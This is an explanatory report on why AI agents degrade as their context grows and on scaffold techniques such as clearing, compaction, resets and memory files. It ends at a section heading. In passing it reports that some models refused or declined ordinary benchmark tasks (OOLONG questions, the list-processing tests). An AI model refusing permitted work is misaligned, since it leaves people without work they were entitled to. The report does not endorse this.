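# Scaffolding or Better Models: What Fixes Long-Context Failures in AI Agents

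## What counts as a long-context failure and what a scaffold is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can look things up, edit files or send messages over many steps instead of answering once. Agents tend to become less reliable as the text they must keep track of grows, and some jobs produce more text than any current model can take in at once. Some engineers address these problems through the software, which can trim old material, keep searchable notes in files, or split a job among several model runs. Others change the model's architecture or train it on longer texts and longer jobs.

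The base model is the trained language model, a fixed set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. The scaffold is all the software around it: the loop, the tools, the stored notes, and the rules for what goes into the model's input. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

### Tokens and the context window

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The amount of text in a given number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words with its current tokenizer and about 750,000 words with earlier models, so a context window with the same number of tokens now holds about a quarter less text.

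The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up at most 922,000. Besides the user's question, the window holds the standing instructions, every earlier message, tool results, images, documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers (Anthropic, *Context windows*).

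The base model retains nothing between calls. Its weights stay the same, so the scaffold has to put anything that should influence the next answer into the next input.

### The loop, and why its context grows

The simplest agent scaffold is named after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022). Earlier approaches had a model either reason in words or issue actions. *ReAct* lets it do both by enlarging the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. At any step, the model can act on its surroundings or write down a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and can influence later steps.

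In a present-day agent, the scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt again. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Bolin points out that in OpenAI's agent, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one.

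Suppose the starting prompt has *c* tokens, and at step *i* the model writes *wᵢ* tokens and the tool returns *rᵢ*. After *n* steps the next input has

*c* + (*w₁* + *r₁*) + (*w₂* + *r₂*) + … + (*wₙ* + *rₙ*)

tokens. Nothing in the plain loop ever subtracts. The model also has only partial control over the *r* terms, since it cannot know that a mailbox search will return forty messages until all forty are in its context. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, which Bolin gives as the reason that managing the window falls to the scaffold.

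### One agent at work

Zeng, Huang and He (2026) built *LOCA-bench*, a set of office tasks in which the instructions stay fixed while the amount of data grows. In one task, the agent must collect final-exam details from Canvas, a course-management site, and from an email inbox, then enter them in an Excel file sorted by start time. Some courses have no exam, some are exempt, and the exam details are mixed in with unrelated announcements and emails. The agent has nearly 70 tools for Canvas, plus tools for email, Excel, files and running Python code.

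The table follows such a run at the setting with the least data. The figures for each step are invented round numbers, chosen so that the totals come close to the averages Zeng and colleagues measured. Across all 15 of their tasks at this setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 21 tool calls and about 33,000 tokens, 11,000 of them tool output.

| Step | What happens | Tokens added | Tokens in context |
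|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Instructions, tool descriptions, the task | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | The agent lists the courses on Canvas | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| 2 | It reads the announcements for one course | 1,200 | 6,700 |
| 3 | It searches the inbox for exam notices | 1,900 | 8,600 |
| 4 | It opens an email that gives one exam's date | 1,000 | 9,600 |
| … | | | |
| 21 | It reports that the file is complete | 600 | 33,000 |

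At step 21, the course list from step 1 is still in the context. This is often useful, because an email may name a course loosely, and the agent then needs the list to find the right row. The text from the other twenty steps is also there, whether or not it still matters.

Zeng and colleagues measure the size of an environment by the tokens it takes to write out everything an agent would need to see. The table's run belongs to the 8,000-token setting. At 128,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 made 78 calls on average, and the average tool result grew from about 530 tokens to about 4,200. The whole run came to 433,000 tokens, but the model's window holds only 200,000. The test scaffold kept the most recent part and dropped the rest, so the agent called its tools again to recover what was lost. It took in 325,000 tokens of tool output from an environment of 128,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had a 400,000-token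 window in the same tests, took in 111,000. The two models differ in much besides their windows and count tokens differently, but one would expect this much re-reading from an agent that keeps losing earlier tool results.

### Three kinds of failure

Opus 4.5 ran into overflow there, which means the material did not fit in its context window. Overflow begins at a fixed number of tokens, and the software determines what happens next. Anthropic's API rejects an oversized input with the error "prompt is too long", while a chat application may drop the oldest messages without notice. A better-trained model with the same window would hit the same limit, though it might waste less of the space.

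In long-context degradation, by contrast, the material fits in the window but the model uses it badly. Engineers also call this "context rot", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes it as gradual. A model therefore has an effective context length, the length up to which it stays reliable on a given kind of task, which is usually shorter than the window. Degradation produces no error message. In one run of the exam task, the model entered only the exams announced on Canvas, ignored the ones in the emails, and never looked up the course identifiers it needed. The averages also suggest that degradation starts well before overflow. At the 64,000-token setting, Opus 4.5's runs averaged 114,000 tokens, well within its window, but its success rate had already dropped from 96% to 65%. Some of that drop may come from having more items to get right.

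Lost state can occur even when no single context gets long. Suppose the agent fills in the spreadsheet on Monday, and someone starts it again on Thursday after a lecturer emails a new exam date. The spreadsheet is still there, but the agent has no record of which emails it had read or why it left one course out, unless the scaffold saved that information. The model cannot carry it from one session to the next by itself, however large its context window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's description of the problem: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". For long coding projects, Anthropic has had one session leave structured written material for the next.

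People often conflate these failures. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* separates finite context from the lack of persistent state, but treats context rot as part of finite context. This is understandable, because a fix for one failure can cause another. Reloading Monday's full transcript on Thursday restores the lost state but fills much of the window. Deleting old messages to prevent overflow can erase state mid-session.

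One can distinguish degradation, overflow and lost state by checking whether the fact the agent needed was in the input at the step where it went wrong. If the fact was there, degradation is the suspected cause, which one can test by giving the model the same step with only the relevant text. If the model still gets it wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake that had little to do with length. If the fact was missing but the agent had seen it earlier in the same run, the cause is overflow or a scaffold that deleted too much. If the agent had seen it in a previous session, the cause is lost state.

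An agent's failure to fetch a fact is hard to classify because it can look like carelessness even when a long context caused it. Zeng and colleagues found that agents stop exploring sooner when their context is already long, so the same agent might well have opened the emails in a smaller inbox. If it would have, the omission counts as degradation.

### The million-token hope

For a while it seemed that larger windows might make most of this unnecessary. In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis announced Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. Its standard window was 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in its predecessor. A limited group of testers could use up to a million tokens, enough for more than 700,000 words, and Google had tried 10 million in research. In a "needle in a haystack" test, where the model has to find one statement planted in a long text, it succeeded 99% of the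 time at lengths up to a million tokens.

Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that the slogan then was "RAG is dead". Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a scaffold technique in which a search step selects passages and puts only those in the prompt. The hope was that if everything fitted in the window, nobody would need to choose passages or build elaborate agents. The present dispute over scaffolds and models goes back to that hope.

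Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, up from 128,000 in Llama 3. Meta trained Scout on contexts of 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised length, and relied on the model's design to help it handle longer ones. In practice, few people could try the full window. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, found outside providers offering between 128,000 and 328,000 tokens. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Meta said that 1.4 million tokens required eight Nvidia H100 processors, and early users on Reddit reported anecdotally that quality began to slip at 32,000. Breunig concludes that Scout never caught on.

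The million-token window has lasted. It is now the default on Anthropic's recent models, and GPT-6 Astra's is only slightly larger, so both companies advertise about the same window size as Google did in 2024. Opinion is still divided on what such a large window is good for, even within Anthropic. In September 2025 its engineers warned against waiting for larger windows, because they expected irrelevant material to cause problems at every window size for the foreseeable future. Six months later, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic told developers that they could load the full trace of a long-running agent and use it directly. Both can be right, since a bigger window directly fixes overflow but at best indirectly helps with the other two failures.

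### The question, stated precisely

When an agent gets better at long tasks, the improvement can come from software around an unchanged model, from a changed model in the same software, or from a model trained to use that software. Write *S*(*m*, *s*) for the success rate of model *m* in scaffold *s* on some kind of task. Let *m′* be a newer model and *s′* a richer scaffold. The scaffold's contribution with the old model is *S*(*m*, *s′*) − *S*(*m*, *s*). The model's contribution in the old scaffold is *S*(*m′*, *s*) − *S*(*m*, *s*). What remains is the interaction, which measures how much more the richer scaffold helps the new model than it helped the old one:

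[*S*(*m′*, *s′*) − *S*(*m′*, *s*)] − [*S*(*m*, *s′*) − *S*(*m*, *s*)]

An interaction is negative when the new model needs the software less, and positive when it gets more out of the software. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a reason to expect negative interactions, because scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and those assumptions become outdated. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 has an apparent case of each kind. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra tools from the scaffold, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished it with a minimal scaffold and only screenshots as input. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's.

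The *Slay the Spire* result does not show that training on memory files made the difference, because a more capable model may simply write better notes. Isolating the effect of the training would require training two copies of the same model, one with memory files and one without, and then testing both with the files available.

The answer may also vary with the kind of task. Finding one course's exam date in a full inbox takes a single good search. Listing every exam requires going through all the material without missing anything, and keeping that list correct for a whole term requires carrying information over from one session to the next. A scaffold that solves the first task may do little for the other two.

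## How agents fail as their context grows

Some causes of long-context degradation act within a single model call, while others build up over many calls because an agent rereads its own history, including its mistakes.

### Attention over more tokens

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each token collects information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. An attention head, one unit of this mechanism, gives every token it can see a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

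weight of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

Attention divides a fixed total weight among all the visible tokens, so every added token takes a share. Suppose only one token matters, and it scores 10 points higher than each of the others. It gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. A real model has many heads in many layers and can learn larger gaps between scores, so this dilution doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, but it makes the right token harder to pick out.

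Irrelevant text is often hard to dismiss because it resembles what the agent needs. An inbox with this term's exam notice probably holds last term's as well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured the effect of such near misses, or distractors, on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In its needle-in-a-haystack tests, only one planted sentence, the "needle", answered the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the distractors gave a professor's best advice or the classmate's worst. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text.

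The researchers also compared needles that closely resembled the question with ones that resembled it loosely. In short texts the better models found both kinds, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster on the loose matches. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it stands to gain from this conclusion. All 18 models are also now old. But the question and the needle stayed the same at every length, so a harder question cannot explain the drop.

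### Errors that stay in the history

An agent writes much of its own context, so its mistakes can affect its later steps. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (Breunig, 2025) names four ways contexts go wrong. In context poisoning, a false statement enters the context and the model keeps referring to it. In context distraction, the context grows so long that the model relies on it and neglects what it learned in training. In context confusion, unnecessary material influences the answer. In context clash, parts of the context contradict each other.

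Breunig's favorite example of poisoning comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes the model playing an early *Pokémon* game. To get past a thirsty guard, the player needs lemonade in the 1996 original but tea in the 2004 remake. Although Gemini was playing the original, it set out to find the tea several times and spent many hours looking. The idea probably came from training data about the remake, but the context then played a part, because a false goal in the history is repeated in every later prompt.

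Stale entries do similar harm. An agent that reads a file at step 5 and edits it at step 40 has both versions in its context, and nothing in the plain loop marks the old one as out of date.

Long histories can also lead agents to repeat themselves. *Gemini 2.5* reports anecdotally that once the Gemini agent's context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so twenty failed attempts in the context may make a twenty-first more likely. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes coding agents that, in long conversations, reread files they have already processed and repeat failed tool calls.

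Agents also lose track of their original instructions as the context grows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a shopping agent that first filters for new goods but, after much navigation, adds a "Renewed" item to the cart, even though the restriction is still in its context. An agent that has lost part of its instructions may also stop too early, because the part it remembers looks finished. Some models also stop early as they approach the limit of their context window.

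Even without any of these problems, small errors compound. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Over 100 steps, that is about 37% when *p* is 0.99 and about 90% when *p* is 0.999. A long context makes this worse if it lowers *p*. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the job succeeds about 13% of the time. The formula underestimates success for an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes, and overestimates it when one mistake makes the next more likely.

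### Constant, linear and quadratic tasks

How much a longer input hurts performance depends on how much of it the answer requires. Let *N* be the number of items in the input, such as emails or lines in a file. In a constant task, the amount of relevant material stays the same as *N* grows. In a linear task, it grows in proportion to *N*. In a quadratic task, the model has to compare all *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of items.

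| Type | Example | Work for 1,000 items | Work for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Find the date of one exam | 1 fact | 1 fact |
| Linear | Count the exams in each department | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
| Quadratic | Find every pair of exams with overlapping content | 499,500 pairs | 49,995,000 pairs |

A good method can sometimes move a task to a type that requires less work. For example, to find exams that clash in time, an agent can sort them by start time and then mostly compare neighbors, rather than compare every pair, which takes quadratic work.

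*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, OOLONG, for tasks of the linear type. Its synthetic half consists of short texts such as spam messages, news headlines and film reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the texts into categories itself and then answer a question about the whole collection: which category is most common, how one user's messages are distributed, or whether the mix changed after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans have counted by hand.

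Scores on the synthetic half, out of 100, fall steadily with length:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant lines and keeping count, since the individual judgments are easy. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Search did not help on the show transcripts, where GPT-5 with a search tool and code execution, limited to five steps, scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the text directly.

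The decline in the table is real, but it overstates how quickly the models get worse at using the material. Some points were lost because models ran out of room to answer or refused to. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because its reasoning hit the output limit first. At that length, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5, although GPT-5.2 got a larger share of its attempts right. The scoring also gets stricter as inputs grow. A numerical answer that is off by *k* earns 0.75 to the power *k*, so a 1% error earns 0.75 when the true count is 100, but only 0.06 when it is 1,000.

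### Why needle scores mislead

Finding a single fact, or "needle", in a long context is a constant task, meaning that the amount of relevant information stays the same as the context grows. Success at it is weak evidence that a model can do linear tasks, where the amount of relevant information grows in proportion to the context. GPT-5.2 did very well on OpenAI's needle benchmark but did worse than the older GPT-5 on OOLONG, which tests linear tasks.

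The best models of late 2026 get nearly perfect scores on such tests. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. This test is harder than Chroma's because the model has to return, for example, the third of several similar passages. A score near 100% means that dilution and near misses no longer keep the model from finding a few passages, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can count 5,000 of them.

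Results on GraphWalks, where the input is a long list of links between nodes, suggest that the gap between task types has narrowed but not closed. Agentpedia, summarizing a document from Anthropic, reports that at a million tokens Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on finding the nodes that link directly to a given one. It scored 79.4 at that length on breadth-first search, which follows links outward from a starting node layer by layer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3 and 68.1 on the same tasks. Since the input length was the same, the difference between the two tasks' scores must come from the kind of task. Mythos 5 scored higher on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens (91.1), but a shorter input also means a smaller graph, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

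### A theory of limited communication

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why counting is harder for a transformer than finding something. A transformer processes each token in its own column of computation, which has no access to later tokens. If the input is split at any point into a prefix and a suffix, any information the answer needs from the prefix must pass from the prefix columns to the suffix columns, and the prefix columns must prepare it without access to the suffix.

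The bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, is a simplified machine whose input is cut into a prefix and a suffix. The machine can pass a summary of *a* bits from the prefix to the suffix, and it can look back at up to *b* tokens of the prefix, judging each one separately. It has to give the right answer from these and the suffix, wherever the cut falls. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if they have to grow with the input.

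Looking up the token at a given position takes no summary and only one look back, and needle tests are much like this. Deciding whether most of 1,000 reviews are positive is harder. If the cut falls in the middle, the first 500 reviews can contain anywhere from 0 to 500 positive ones, and for any two of these counts, some second half would make the majority positive for one count but not the other. The summary therefore has to distinguish 501 possibilities, which takes 9 bits, and it needs more bits as the input grows. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the summary still has to grow when individual reviews can be looked at again, even if the number of looks grows almost as fast as the input.

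Checking pairs of earlier numbers is much harder than checking them one at a time. In one problem, the machine has to decide whether any two earlier numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of some number *m*. If the machine can look back only a fixed number of times, its summary has to grow at least in proportion to the input. When only one earlier number has to be added to the last, a single look back is enough.

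A task whose workload grows linearly with its input can still be BAPO-easy, because it may need little bandwidth. For example, telling whether the number of positive reviews is odd or even requires reading every review, but one bit is enough to summarize those already read.

The proofs are about BAPOs, and they extend to real language models only if the conjecture holds that these models can reliably pass just a small, fixed amount of information across the cut. A BAPO is more powerful than a transformer in some ways, since it has unlimited computing power on each side of the cut and perfect knowledge of positions. But it can look back only at the raw tokens, while a transformer can also attend to intermediate results.

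In experiments where GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models answered without reasoning first, most did well on easy problems at every length, but none did better than guessing on hard problems with 200 items. This fits the conjecture, but the usable capacity would have to be tiny, because a count of 200 items fits in eight bits. Schnabel and colleagues do not know what would make it that small.

Writing out its reasoning can help a model avoid these failures. A machine with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 can provably solve any problem a computer can solve if it can write down enough intermediate steps. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens on inputs of a few hundred items at most. But on a long enough input the steps no longer fit, as the unanswered OOLONG questions show.

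### Agents inside long histories

An agent has to act on its context as well as answer questions about it. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 tasks on live websites into two parts. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later be asked to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

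Four models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4) completed 40% to 50% of the tasks without the inserted records. In long histories, success fell below 10% for the worst affected. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, dropped only from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Most failed runs hit the step limit. GPT-4.1 got stuck in a loop in 44% of its runs and progressed too slowly in another 33%. Agents had trouble leaving a loop even when instructed to recognize it and try something else. Early stopping was less common, at 16% for Claude 3.7 and 7% for GPT-4.1. In one such run, the agent had to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on Carnival's website. It remembered to look for cruises on the site but forgot the route, and it stopped after a general search.

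The comparison with the baseline is not entirely fair because, after the inserted tasks, the agent starts on an unrelated website and has to find its way back, which it doesn't have to do in the baseline. GPT-4.1 failed to find its way back in 72% of its runs. Chung and colleagues also found no clear trend in the types of failure as histories grew, so the labels are better evidence of how these agents fail in general than of how longer histories affect them.

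In *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at how widely the evidence was spread in records of the same length. They simulated a guessing game in which a player identifies a hidden *Pokémon* character by calling search tools and getting feedback on each guess. Models then answered questions about records of the game, which ran from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 averaged below 30%, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at 2 million. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on 128,000-token records and the number of tokens it had to go through to gather the evidence for one answer.

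| What the question is about | Form of the record | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on guesses | Few long turns | 536 | 68.2% |
| Feedback on guesses | Many short turns | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Tool output | Many short turns | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Tool output | Few long turns | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Scores differed by 43 points between records of the same length, so total length cannot explain the gap. How widely the evidence is spread is a plausible explanation, but the types of question also differed, and the comparison uses only four averages from one model. Models also do worse when the content is unfamiliar. On shorter records, GPT-4.1 identified the hidden character 30% to 40% of the time, but when Fang and colleagues replaced all names and attributes with codes, nearly every model's success rate fell to almost zero.

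*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji et al., 2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. As an agent working from a command line, the small model GPT-5-nano fixed 31 of 100 bugs, in runs that mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The researchers then gave models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file they needed, and asked for the repair in one answer. GPT-5-nano fixed none of the bugs this way, and Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7%.

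Raju and colleagues attribute the gap between the agent and single-answer results to long context, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The agent could run commands and see the results, while the single answer had to be a correctly formatted patch on the first try. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. A single-answer test with a short input would have shown how much of the gap came from length. Failed agent runs were longer than successful ones, but the researchers acknowledge that harder bugs might simply take more steps.

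Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents ran on. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. The model also finished *Pokémon*, which suggests that loops like Gemini's are no longer inevitable.

### Length, difficulty or planning

A test can show that length itself causes failures only if it lengthens the input without making the task harder. Chroma ran such a test on finding a single fact. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even though they could retrieve the relevant information. Length is harder to isolate for agents. In the exam task that Zeng and colleagues built, for example, more data also means more exams to list.

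In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had models do the same small operation on every line of a long list, such as adding numbers or sorting a few codes, and scored each line separately. A longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but the share of correct lines should stay the same unless length itself reduces accuracy. Averaged over seven open-weight models, that share fell by 62.8% in relative terms as input and output together grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% to 55%.

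When sorting codes, models often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong codes, so they could still sort but had failed to find the right codes. At 128,000 tokens, removing line numbers cut accuracy by 64% for sorting and 66% for looking up variables. The effect of length also depended on the task. DeepSeek still got 96% of the arithmetic right at that length but only 26% of the table transformations. Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and they left out closed models, which often declined the task or stopped early in trial runs. Their figures are therefore probably lower than a leading model with reasoning and a code tool would achieve.

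Wang and colleagues tested tasks closer to real agent work, but without this control. They lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. The performance of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 often held steady through the first extensions and then dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of more than 3,100 failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40, its labels agreed well with a human judge's.

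Four of the categories (bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, and earlier mistakes carried forward) made up 72.5% of the failures. Forgotten constraints, memory limits and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%. So forgetting probably didn't cause most of these failures, although a long context can also lead to a bad plan. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix the main problems. Their results don't really support that conclusion, which they would need to test by running the same tasks on a much stronger model.

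The robot tasks show that an agent can fail even with little context. An agent that reliably moves one colored cube may fail completely when the job has three steps. Three steps produce only a short history, so poor planning or execution is a much more likely cause than context length.

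## Shortening the history and storing it outside the window

The plain agent loop never removes anything from the context, so a scaffold may delete old material, replace it with something shorter, or keep a copy in a file for the agent to consult later. These methods only change which parts of the history are in the model's context at the next step, and don't make the base model better at planning.

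### Clearing tool results and reasoning

Old tool results are the natural thing to remove first because they usually take up most of the space. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare eight review articles, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the end, the context held 335,000 tokens. The articles made up 96% of that, although the agent had already taken notes on them.

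Clearing replaces old tool results with a short placeholder. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing begins once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. LangChain, a popular software library, has the same defaults in its *ClearToolUsesEdit*. The agent's tool calls stay in the context, so the context still shows that the agent opened a particular file. Developers can exempt certain tools. They can also require each clearing to free a minimum number of tokens, because changing old text makes the next call more expensive. In the aging task, clearing kept the context below 174,000 tokens.

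The agent loses the content of the old results but can often recover it by calling the tool again. This works for a file on disk, but not for a web page that has since changed or an action the agent shouldn't repeat, such as submitting a form. He also advises against clearing when an agent has to compare passages side by side, because the agent would keep reloading them.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports that clearing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search agents, and that adding memory files raised the gain to 39%. In a separate test of 100-turn web searches, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish runs that would otherwise have overflowed the context window. Anthropic gives no absolute scores for the internal test, so it is hard to judge how large a 29% improvement is.

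A scaffold can also clear the reasoning a model writes before it acts, keeping only the reasoning from a set number of recent turns. On older Claude models, Anthropic's default keeps only the last turn's reasoning. On newer ones, including Opus since version 4.5 and all the Fable models, it keeps everything. Deleting reasoning can remove the reason for an earlier decision, which the agent can't recover with a tool call. An agent that left a course out of the exam spreadsheet because the course was exempt may later notice only that a row is missing, and add it.

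### Compaction

Compaction shortens the whole history, including the agent's own messages. When the context reaches a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens in Anthropic's API, a model writes a summary, and the agent continues with the summary in place of everything before it. In one of its standard prompts, Anthropic asks the model to include the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and any promises made to the user. It also asks for the approaches that failed, so that the agent won't try them again. Developers can write their own instructions, for example to keep every lifespan figure with the name of its organism.

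In the aging task, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced some 330,000 tokens of history. He checked the summary for six facts. It contained all three that were central to the task, such as the median lifespan of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. The check was crude because it searched for short strings, such as "18" and "60", that could match by accident. Still, a summary less than 1% as long as the original has to leave out nearly all the figures in such tables. Anthropic's documentation calls compaction "less ideal" for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables.

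A long run may go through several compactions, with each new summary based partly on the previous one. A detail can be lost in any round, and an error in one summary can pass into the next.

### Context resets

A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model rushed to finish as it neared the limit of its window. Anthropic's engineers call this "context anxiety", and compaction alone did not stop it.

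Both operations leave a model with a short text in a mostly empty window. The base model retains nothing between calls, so they can differ only in what the new context contains and how the scaffold presents it, either as a shortened version of the agent's own conversation or as a document from a predecessor. They also carry a similar risk, since the new agent starts without whatever the handoff omits.

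Developers choose when to reset, for instance at the end of a work session. Khanal, Tao and Zhou suggest a trigger based on the agent's behavior in *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Their detector measures the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is higher when the calls are spread more evenly over different tools. When entropy rises above a threshold, the scaffold would save the agent's progress and restart the agent from the last verified checkpoint.

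They have not tested such resets, and the detector looks too sensitive. With five calls, an agent crosses the threshold of 1.711 bits by using at least four different tools, which an agent that is working properly may well do. DeepSeek V3 triggered the detector in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, yet it was among the best models on them.

### Memory files

A memory store lets an agent save notes outside the window. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder that the developer hosts. An automatic instruction tells the model to look in the folder before doing anything else. The model decides when and what to write, although if clearing is turned on, it also gets a warning before old results are cleared.

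This operation targets lost state between sessions more directly than the earlier ones. He ran a follow-up to the aging task twice. With an empty folder, the agent read all eight articles and its context grew to 334,000 tokens. When the folder held 3,000 tokens of notes from an earlier session on four of the articles, the agent read only the other four and its context peaked at 173,000 tokens. He compared tokens and file reads, not the quality of the final text. The notes didn't reduce the context of the session that produced them, which still reached 172,000 tokens, because writing something down doesn't remove it from the context.

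An agent can also write its notes too late. In another run, the agent had clearing, compaction and memory files. It loaded four articles in a single step, which pushed the context from 170,000 tokens to past both triggers, and the scaffold compacted the history before the agent's next turn. The agent then wrote its notes on those four articles from the summary, without reopening them.

According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of hard research questions that agents answer by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Anthropic gives only the two scores, so it is unclear whether the notes recovered material that had left the context or helped in some other way, such as by making the agent state its findings clearly. The benefit also depends heavily on the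 model taking the notes, and later Claude models write far more useful notes than early ones did.

### Searchable logs

Memory files contain what the agent chose to save. A log contains everything, because the scaffold writes it automatically.

MemGPT, a system that Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, already combined notes with a searchable history. It borrowed an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) rebuilt it to compare with their own system. Their version of MemGPT has a notepad that always stays in the context, an archive for longer passages, and a search tool for all past messages. It warns the model when the context is about 70% full. At the limit, it removes older messages to free about half the window and condenses them into a running summary.

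Their own system, GrepMem, is simpler. It uses ordinary compaction, but the scaffold also appends every message, tool call and tool output to a plain-text file. After the first compaction, the agent gets a tool for searching that file, modeled on grep, a standard program that prints the lines matching a pattern. The pattern can be a word or a regular expression such as "RB-\d+", which matches "RB-" followed by one or more digits. The tool returns ten matches at a time with their neighboring lines, or just the number of matching lines. The log keeps everything, but the agent recovers a detail only if it runs a search with a pattern that matches.

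### An identifier needed 100 steps later

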